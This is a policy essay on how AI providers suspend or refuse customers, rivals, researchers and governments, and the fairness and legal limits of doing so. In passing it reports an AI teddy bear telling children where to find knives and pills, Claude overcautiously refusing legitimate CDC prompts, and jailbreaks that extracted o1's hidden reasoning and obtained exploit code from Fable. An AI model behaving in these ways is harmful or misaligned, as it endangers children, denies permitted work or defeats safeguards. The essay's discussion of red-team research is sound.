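The simplest improvement is to match the sanction to the strength of the evidence. A provider could respond to a weak signal with a rate limit or a request for more information, and keep permanent bans for well-supported cases. The sanction should also depend on how dangerous the suspected activity is. A provider should suspend a suspected extortionist immediately and investigate afterwards, but it can give a suspected spammer more time because a few more hours of spam do less damage.

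Human review of every ban would be expensive. At five minutes each, 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or about 950 full-time reviewers for six months. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals, at 15 minutes each, would take about 100 reviewers. If each reviewer cost $50,000 for the half-year, the total would be $5 million, which Anthropic could easily afford. A small provider would find it harder, although it would also have fewer appeals.

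Advance notice works best for established business customers. A company with a verified owner and a long payment history could get two days to respond to an accusation that involves no immediate danger, though a distiller could use those two days to collect more of the model's answers. During a suspension, one administrator should still be able to see the bills, cancel keys and file an appeal. This would have solved the problem of the company whose keys reportedly kept working after its administrators lost access.

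Britain has faced a similar problem with payment accounts. The UK government's *Payment account terminations and freedom of expression* (2023) describes how the government reviewed the rules after PayPal temporarily suspended several accounts, including those of the Free Speech Union, a campaign group. The government decided to lengthen the notice period for terminations to 90 days, with exceptions such as suspected crime. Longer notice where the risk is low would also suit AI providers well, though they could not give a suspected hacker 90 days.

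Letting banned users export their data would reduce the harm of a mistaken ban, with few drawbacks. Anthropic already lets banned consumers do this without contacting the company, but it may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. Restrictions are sensible for malware or images of child abuse, but it would be excessive for a novelist to lose a year of notes over one disputed scene. The case is harder for distillers, because an export could give them the replies they wanted, though competent ones will have saved those already.

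Exported conversations would also give an outside reviewer evidence to examine. EU users of social networks can already take disputes to certified bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, but the companies don't always cooperate. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, the centre had decided 29 of more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube by the end of August, and YouTube had supplied none of the disputed content.

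An AI provider could block outside review even more easily, because the prompts are private and the provider controls the evidence that links one account to another. To judge a ban, a reviewer would need the user's permission to read the conversations and confidential access to the provider's technical evidence. The review would also need a deadline, because a correct decision after six months would do little for a company that has already lost its customers. Sending every appeal to an outside body would be slow and expensive, so the body could start with bans that shut down whole organizations or take away people's livelihoods.

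## Rivals, business customers and researchers who lost access

A provider can cut off a customer unfairly even when it has made no mistake about them. Anthropic can terminate a competitor's account as well as a scammer's, and OpenAI can do the same to a researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw. In the best-known cases, the customer was named and responded publicly, so outsiders can compare the two sides' versions of events.

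### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf made a programming tool that offered models from several providers. In early June 2025 it reported that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to two Claude models, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity.

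News reports said that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic first replied that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed that the reported sale was the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

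The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic picked Windsurf. The American Bazaar reported that three other programming tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 at launch, while Windsurf had none. Anthropic also acted before either company had confirmed the sale.

Windsurf found other companies that could supply the older Claude models, and its users could still use a newer one with their own API keys. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, which makes Devin, then bought the company and announced that Claude was fully available on Windsurf again. A capacity shortage probably wouldn't have ended just as the owner changed, so I think access depended on who owned Windsurf.

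Anthropic cut off OpenAI that summer. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August. Anthropic said OpenAI had breached its commercial terms, which forbid customers to build competing products. Its spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder's summary in *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

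OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, called the comparisons "industry standard" and said the decision was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Nulty replied that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but Anthropic did not make clear how the restriction would affect OpenAI's existing tests.

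This exception is hard to apply. OpenAI's tests reportedly covered programming and writing as well as prompts about self-harm, defamation and the sexual abuse of children. If Claude handles a self-harm prompt better than GPT-5 does, OpenAI can use that result to make GPT-5 safer, which also makes GPT-5 a stronger competitor to Claude. Anthropic therefore has to judge how OpenAI intends to use the results, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, later that August the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models early in the summer.

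### Coding tools that ran on subscriptions

In 2026 the argument moved to software that competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Two well-known examples, OpenCode and OpenClaw, are harnesses, which are programs that send work to a model, read the reply and decide what to send next. Many people connected them to Claude with the login token from a monthly subscription instead of paying for each request through the API.

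The subscription was about ten times cheaper than API access, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026). At that ratio, someone who used up a $200 subscription would get work worth $2,000 at API prices. A provider can afford this if most subscribers use only a small part of their allowance, but a harness can run all night without the breaks a person needs to eat and sleep.

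On 9 January 2026 Anthropic stopped subscription passes from working in outside tools. A developer's account, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), says this broke thousands of people's work overnight, without advance notice or a guide to switching. Anthropic's systems also banned some users' accounts. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that an employee soon promised to make the policy clearer and confirmed that the company had lifted all the known bans.

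Anthropic's main explanation was that outside harnesses caused faults it could not diagnose. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* adds that tools like OpenCode disguised their requests as coming from Claude Code, which helps Anthropic's case. VentureBeat also reported that the same crackdown restricted rival laboratories such as Elon Musk's xAI.

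Anthropic wrote the ban on using subscription passes in outside tools into its terms in February, about six weeks after it began blocking the practice. In April it told subscribers they would have to buy extra usage or an API key to keep using OpenClaw and similar tools. This time it cited demand and offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

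By then Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, worked for OpenAI. According to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*, he tried and failed to talk Anthropic out of the April change. He then accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product before locking out the open-source one. Anthropic has not answered that accusation directly, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*. Anthropic also briefly suspended his account that month, which made the dispute look personal, though no public evidence shows that it was.

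OpenAI, by contrast, worked with OpenCode so that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans there. Google seems to have been stricter than Anthropic. In a thread on its developer forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, paying customers complained of bans without warning and asked Google to slow heavy users down instead. The request is sensible because a rate limit solves excess demand while letting customers keep their accounts.

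### When may a supplier refuse a rival?

Companies can usually choose their customers, but competition law prohibits some refusals to supply by dominant companies, which have enough market power to act without much regard for their rivals.

American courts apply this exception narrowly. The leading case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), concerned a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. The company ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets to its mountains even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it seemed to be giving up sales to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

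European law starts from *Bronner* (1998), in which a large publisher refused to let a smaller Austrian newspaper join its home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that such a refusal is unlawful only if the service is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the rival, and the supplier has no objective justification. In 2025 the court relaxed this test for platforms. Google had refused to let an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The court held that the app's maker did not have to prove Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built it for other companies to use. Google could still justify a refusal by showing that access would endanger the platform's security.

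Windsurf's complaint resembles *Aspen Skiing* in some ways. Anthropic had been selling to Windsurf, stopped, and reportedly turned down an offer to pay. It kept supplying similar tools and had its own competing product. The harm can also spread beyond one company, because any start-up built on Claude now has to consider that it might lose its main supplier if it sells itself to OpenAI. That gives Anthropic some influence over who can buy the start-up. If every provider acted this way, programming tools would have no neutral supplier.

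Anthropic would first argue that it was not dominant. In June 2025 Windsurf could offer its users models from Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic had far less control of its market than the ski company that owned three of four mountains. Because computing capacity was short, Anthropic could also turn away one buyer and sell the same computing time to another without losing revenue, which gives a court less reason to infer that it meant to hurt the first. A judge who ordered Anthropic to supply OpenAI would have to set the price, volume and terms, and revise them with each new model. OpenAI also had frontier models of its own, so it would struggle to argue that Claude was indispensable.

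I think Anthropic would have won both cases. The makers of coding tools might do better in Europe if they could show that Anthropic dominates a narrower market, such as models for programming. They can still buy Claude through the API, so their complaint is about price. Anthropic sells Claude Code at the subscription rate, while a competing tool's users pay several times more for the same model. Under European law this is a margin squeeze, which can be an abuse in its own right. The US Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 2009, in a case where the supplier had no duty to deal with its rivals.

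A provider that cites safety would find its decision easier to defend under either system, because both recognize security as a justification. That gives providers a reason to describe commercial decisions as safety measures.

### The teddy bear that talked about knives

OpenAI was clearly acting on safety concerns when it suspended the toy maker FoloToy in November 2025. The Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organization, had tested FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that the bear explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes. It also told the researchers where to find knives and pills in a house, and asked about the user's sexual preferences.

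OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. FoloToy did not dispute the findings. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, promised an internal safety audit, and the company reportedly took its other AI toys off sale too, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*.

Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy seemed to have access to OpenAI's models again soon after the suspension. AFP found the bear running on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy, like a banned hacker, could switch to another supplier, so OpenAI's suspension could not by itself make the toy safe.

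OpenAI had far more influence over FoloToy than it has over an anonymous user. FoloToy had a brand to protect and had to answer to retailers and worried parents, and it could not return under a false name and keep selling the same bear. Researchers could buy the toy again and check whether it had improved. OpenAI could also offer to restore access in return for specific changes, which works only if the customer wants the account back and can be held to a promise.

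Enforcement in this case depended largely on publicity. The consumer group found the problem, and OpenAI acted after the report came out. A business that breaks the rules where outsiders can't test the model, such as an insurer using it to sort claims, might go unnoticed for much longer.

### Researchers who probe the models

To find flaws like Kumma's before someone else does, researchers attack a system as an adversary would, which they call red teaming. This often means asking a model for things it should refuse, and those requests can break the provider's rules.

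In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which hid its full reasoning from users. OpenAI emailed people who tried to extract that reasoning, telling them to stop or risk losing access to the model. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla received a warning after a series of jailbreaks. He wrote that he was "on the get banned list" and protested that he was doing research, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*. One of OpenAI's motives for the warnings was commercial. Its announcement of o1 listed competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding the reasoning, and the later distillation campaigns show how much rivals wanted it.

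Some researchers have lost their accounts altogether. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. The paper withholds most details to protect the people involved, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors, who showed that Midjourney could reproduce images from well-known films. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked his cards and email addresses when he tried to return.

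The paper argues that such cases discourage far more research than they stop directly. An academic who loses an account may be unable to finish other projects that depend on the same model. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test. Some choose tamer problems or share their findings only with friends. Others test Meta's Llama models because they can download the weights and have no account to lose, which leaves the most widely used commercial models with less scrutiny.

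The threat of a ban deters researchers more than most people because they work under their real names. They also gain little from taking the risk, since most of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to the public.

The evidence for the size of the effect is thin, because Longpre and coauthors drew it from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They point out that their sample leaves out people who gave up the idea of safety research altogether, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, they had suffered from these policies themselves, and they also wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. A survey that asked researchers which tests they had dropped, and why, would give better evidence than another list of suspensions.

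### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments, one of which is a legal safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. In the United States, companies could otherwise bring civil claims against people who get around technical restrictions, under one law on computer fraud and another on breaking digital locks. Researchers could still be prosecuted, for example for generating illegal images.

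A company that has promised not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. Under the second commitment, a technical safe harbor, the company therefore makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research and reinstates those it has wrongly penalized. It may not restrict research merely because the results would hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

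Any banned hacker could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal bases protection on a later review of the person's conduct. Anyone who broke the law or never reported the flaw gets no protection. This works well when a test does little harm on its own, such as getting a chatbot to insult someone, but badly for a request about making a virus more dangerous, because the person would still have the answer after a finding of bad faith.

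Checking people in advance is safer in such cases, and the paper offers a way to do it without letting the company decide who gets access. Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers, issue them keys and answer for any misuse. As a weaker alternative, a company could keep control of access but publish its criteria, reply by a deadline and let independent reviewers hear appeals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the argument to American policymakers, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

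### What the providers have adopted

OpenAI responded first, extending its existing safe harbor for security research after reading an early draft of the paper. The extension covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found its scope ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbors in 2024, but only for research on traditional security problems such as account break-ins, and each company kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

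A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the paper's authors, still found no major developer that protected outside testers comprehensively. OpenAI's usage policies, effective 29 October 2025, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who means to rely on the earlier promise would be wise to get written permission first.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop. It protects only people who test those companies' systems. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy may not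 cover research on bias or harmful answers, a gap HackerOne wants to fill.

Providers have been much quicker to build vetted-access programs, in which they check someone's identity and purpose and then loosen a model's safeguards. OpenAI began one for cybersecurity in February 2026 (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it) and reorganized it in August into two levels. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and removes the filters that screen security-related requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for attack-like work, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests the difference was enormous:

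| Model and access level | Share of advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Anthropic's equivalent, Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners, including Amazon and Apple, and up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Quartz (2026).

These programs are valuable, but they meet a different need from a safe harbor. A Daybreak user may use OpenAI's model to test systems they own or have permission to test. Under the program, OpenAI does not invite them to look for flaws in the model itself, publish the results and keep the account. Members must also accept identity checks and monitoring, and individual users must log in with a physical security key. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* pointed out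 that users at the top level had to give up zero data retention when OpenAI widened the program in April, so OpenAI can see what they are working on.

Vetted users can lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026 OpenAI removed an unknown number of individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a fault in its verification process. "This was our error," OpenAI says on its help page, where it invites them to apply again but warns that approval is not guaranteed. It also says there that verification allows no retries or appeals. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who had held access for more than a month, verified again as asked, and was then found ineligible. Support staff said they could not change the result.

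### Telling safety from commerce

Outsiders cannot see a provider's motives for closing an account, but they can infer them partly from whether it had published the rule beforehand, treats similar customers alike, and gave as much notice as the danger allowed.

| Case | Rule published first? | Similar customers treated alike? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Anthropic cited none | No, similar tools kept direct access | Less than five days |
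| OpenAI | Yes, against competing products | Partly, since xAI also faced restrictions | None reported |
| Coding tools, January | Explicit rule came in February | All outside tools, but not Claude Code | None |
| Coding tools, April | Yes | All outside tools, but not Claude Code | Yes, with a credit |
| FoloToy | Yes, on harmful content | Not known | None reported |
| Probing of o1 | Yes, against getting around safeguards | Not known | A warning before any ban |
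| Daybreak Blue | Yes, but the check was faulty | Only individual accounts affected | None reported |

Windsurf's cut-off is the weakest example of rule enforcement, and Anthropic's own explanation for it was commercial. The OpenAI case shows the limits of requiring a published rule. Anthropic had one, but it protects Anthropic from competition, so even consistent enforcement would not make the cut-off a safety measure. A published rule does warn customers that they could lose access, and Windsurf had no such warning.

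Equal treatment is the most revealing of the three because a provider can't easily fake it. In June 2025, OpenAI agreed to develop products with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. If a Mattel toy failed as badly as Kumma did, suspending Mattel would show much more about OpenAI's priorities than suspending a small company like FoloToy.

How much notice is fair depends on the danger. OpenAI was right to act at once when a toy was telling children where to find knives. There was no such emergency in January 2026. The harnesses had been running for months, and Anthropic's complaint was about faults and support. A month's warning would have used some of Anthropic's computing time and saved its customers a good deal of trouble. The April change was better, and the cost of heavy use is a believable reason for it, but exempting Claude Code still gave Anthropic's own product an advantage.

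The same questions apply when a provider decides who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic now choose which security companies get the strongest tools first, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described vendors scrambling for access. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but the company was at the time limiting its more permissive model to vetted organizations and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In September, OpenAI planned to restrict the most advanced security features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

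Safety is a good reason to keep such a group small. But a security firm left out of it may lose customers to one that was admitted, and it will have nothing to appeal, because it was never banned. OpenAI could publish the criteria for joining and let an outside reviewer check whether firms that compete with its own security products wait longer for admission than other applicants.

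## Governments that lose access and governments that order cut-offs

A government can punish an AI provider in ways that no scammer or rival can. Anthropic loses some sales by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies. When it tried to limit what the American military could do with Claude, the military moved to shut it out of defence work. Then in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner who used its two newest models.

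### Companies owned from unsupported countries

Before September 2025, some Chinese companies used Claude through subsidiaries they had set up abroad. Anthropic then barred companies that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, from unsupported countries. ChatGPT was already unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), so the new element was the ownership test. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) nevertheless called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

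Anthropic argues that the law in countries like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their staff abroad want. It also argues, on commercial grounds, that these companies could use Claude to compete with American and allied ones.

Ownership is a crude guide to that danger. As written, the rule excludes Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely, even if an engineer in Gothenburg only wants help with brake software. A firm that is 49% Chinese-owned passes the 50% test, although its largest shareholder may run it.

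The wording in force since 12 November 2026 deals with the second problem more clearly. As EconoTimes reported, the restriction covers organizations headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, and organizations that are controlled or mostly owned by people or organizations there. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its 2025 announcement already mentioned control. But the 50% example in that announcement covered only corporate owners, while the new text also includes individuals.

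Control of a company is harder to check than the percentage of shares someone owns. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 60% of a German one. The Chinese company's share of the German firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it can direct the German firm through the Singapore one. A founder in Shanghai might also hold 10% of a company's shares but most of the votes. Agreements about voting are often private, so Anthropic will depend heavily on what customers tell it.

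OpenAI restricts access by country, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from China and other places it doesn't support. A location block is easier to apply than an ownership test because the provider can check where a request seems to come from. It is also easier to evade, since a user can send requests through a server in a supported country.

Like other bans, both kinds of rule work best on organizations that use their real names. Chinese laboratories and state-backed hackers kept reaching Claude through false accounts and resellers. Free Malaysia Today reports that the absence of American products has also helped Chinese models grow, including those from Alibaba and Baidu. The restrictions gave Chinese developers a large market without ChatGPT, though China would surely have built its own models anyway.

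### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with Israel's military was over how the military used its services. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, which had investigated with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarizes the investigation. The unit had reportedly begun storing calls there in 2022, after concluding that its own computers could not hold a whole population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

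In May, Microsoft had said that, as far as it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. After the Guardian's article, it opened a new review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president told staff that the company's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The company continued its other work in Israel, including cybersecurity.

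Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so its investigators did not open the unit's files. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Without them, Microsoft might still have believed what it announced in May.

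The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, before the decision, according to a Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next. Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the unit had lost no operational capability. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but their account fits the Guardian's.

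Microsoft took seven weeks to act, which gave the unit plenty of time to move the recordings. Suspending the services on the day the article appeared might have kept the unit from retrieving them, but it would have meant acting against a government on the basis of a newspaper report, and it could have cut off intelligence unrelated to mass surveillance. There is no public evidence that the ban did more than end Microsoft's part in the programme.

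Berger asks how far a supplier's responsibility extends. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not only to storing the recordings, should it also worry about an analyst writing up the results in Word? A published policy would at least let customers know the answer before they build on Azure.

### Anthropic's two limits on the American military

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It did not allow mass surveillance of Americans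 or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

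The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. The objection is serious, because commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do, and voters can't remove Anthropic's board. But the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

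Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally applied the supply chain label under two separate laws.

Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the agreement was worth. Any other provider considering rejecting a contract term the Pentagon wants now has to weigh that risk as well as the loss of one customer.

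The government's conduct makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which have reached opposite results:

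| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the label under the other law |
| 27 August | District court | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one |

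The law before the California court concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty. The law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

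The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law from 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Anthropic decides how to train each new version of Claude, so it could make a future version refuse military tasks. The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that the judges thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

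The majority's reading could cover almost any provider, since all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears beside words like "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic was entitled to respond before it was penalized. Lin thought it was. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It added that Anthropic had in any case responded later and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

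The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

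### Limits that a provider cannot check

The lawsuits also showed that Anthropic can do little about a customer that breaks its rules on a military network. Nobody disputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a safeguard that scores prompts for risk. But Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything, so the two limits exist only in the contract.

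During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. The American military was selecting targets with Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He also said that a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

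Even a full record of the Minab strike might not show a breach of Anthropic's rules. If Claude had suggested the target and an officer had approved it, the ban on autonomous killing would probably not have applied. But Anthropic would still need to know about such a mistake to judge whether Claude is reliable enough for this work and whether the rules should restrict more than fully autonomous weapons.

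Anthropic could train Claude to refuse forbidden tasks, which works without anyone monitoring its use. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a model given a list of phone records may not be able to tell whether the people listed are Americans, or whether a human will review its answer. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, training Claude to refuse military tasks could also support a supply chain label.

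Questioning a government's use of AI has also proved risky for an AI company. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working.

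Anthropic's remaining option is to stop supplying new versions. This threat takes effect slowly, becoming more serious as the installed model falls behind newer ones. It is also indiscriminate, because a logistics office that had done nothing wrong would lose the newer model along with whichever unit broke the rules.

It would be better for the Pentagon to keep records of how it uses the model and let an inspector with a security clearance check them. The inspector could tell Anthropic whether anyone had broken the limits, without revealing the operation. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, which seems unlikely given that it punished a supplier over two contract terms. Until it does, enforcement will depend mostly on leaks, as it did for Microsoft.

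### The June order against foreign users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't offer it to the public.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the government ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier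 model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic, which badly wanted the order lifted, tested other models and reported that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers, because the other models stayed online.

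Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Nationality doesn't appear in most of a provider's records. A French engineer in Texas may have a Texan address, an American bank card and a work account with an American employer. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers might also have to control indirect access, such as when an automated agent sends a foreign employee's request to the model.

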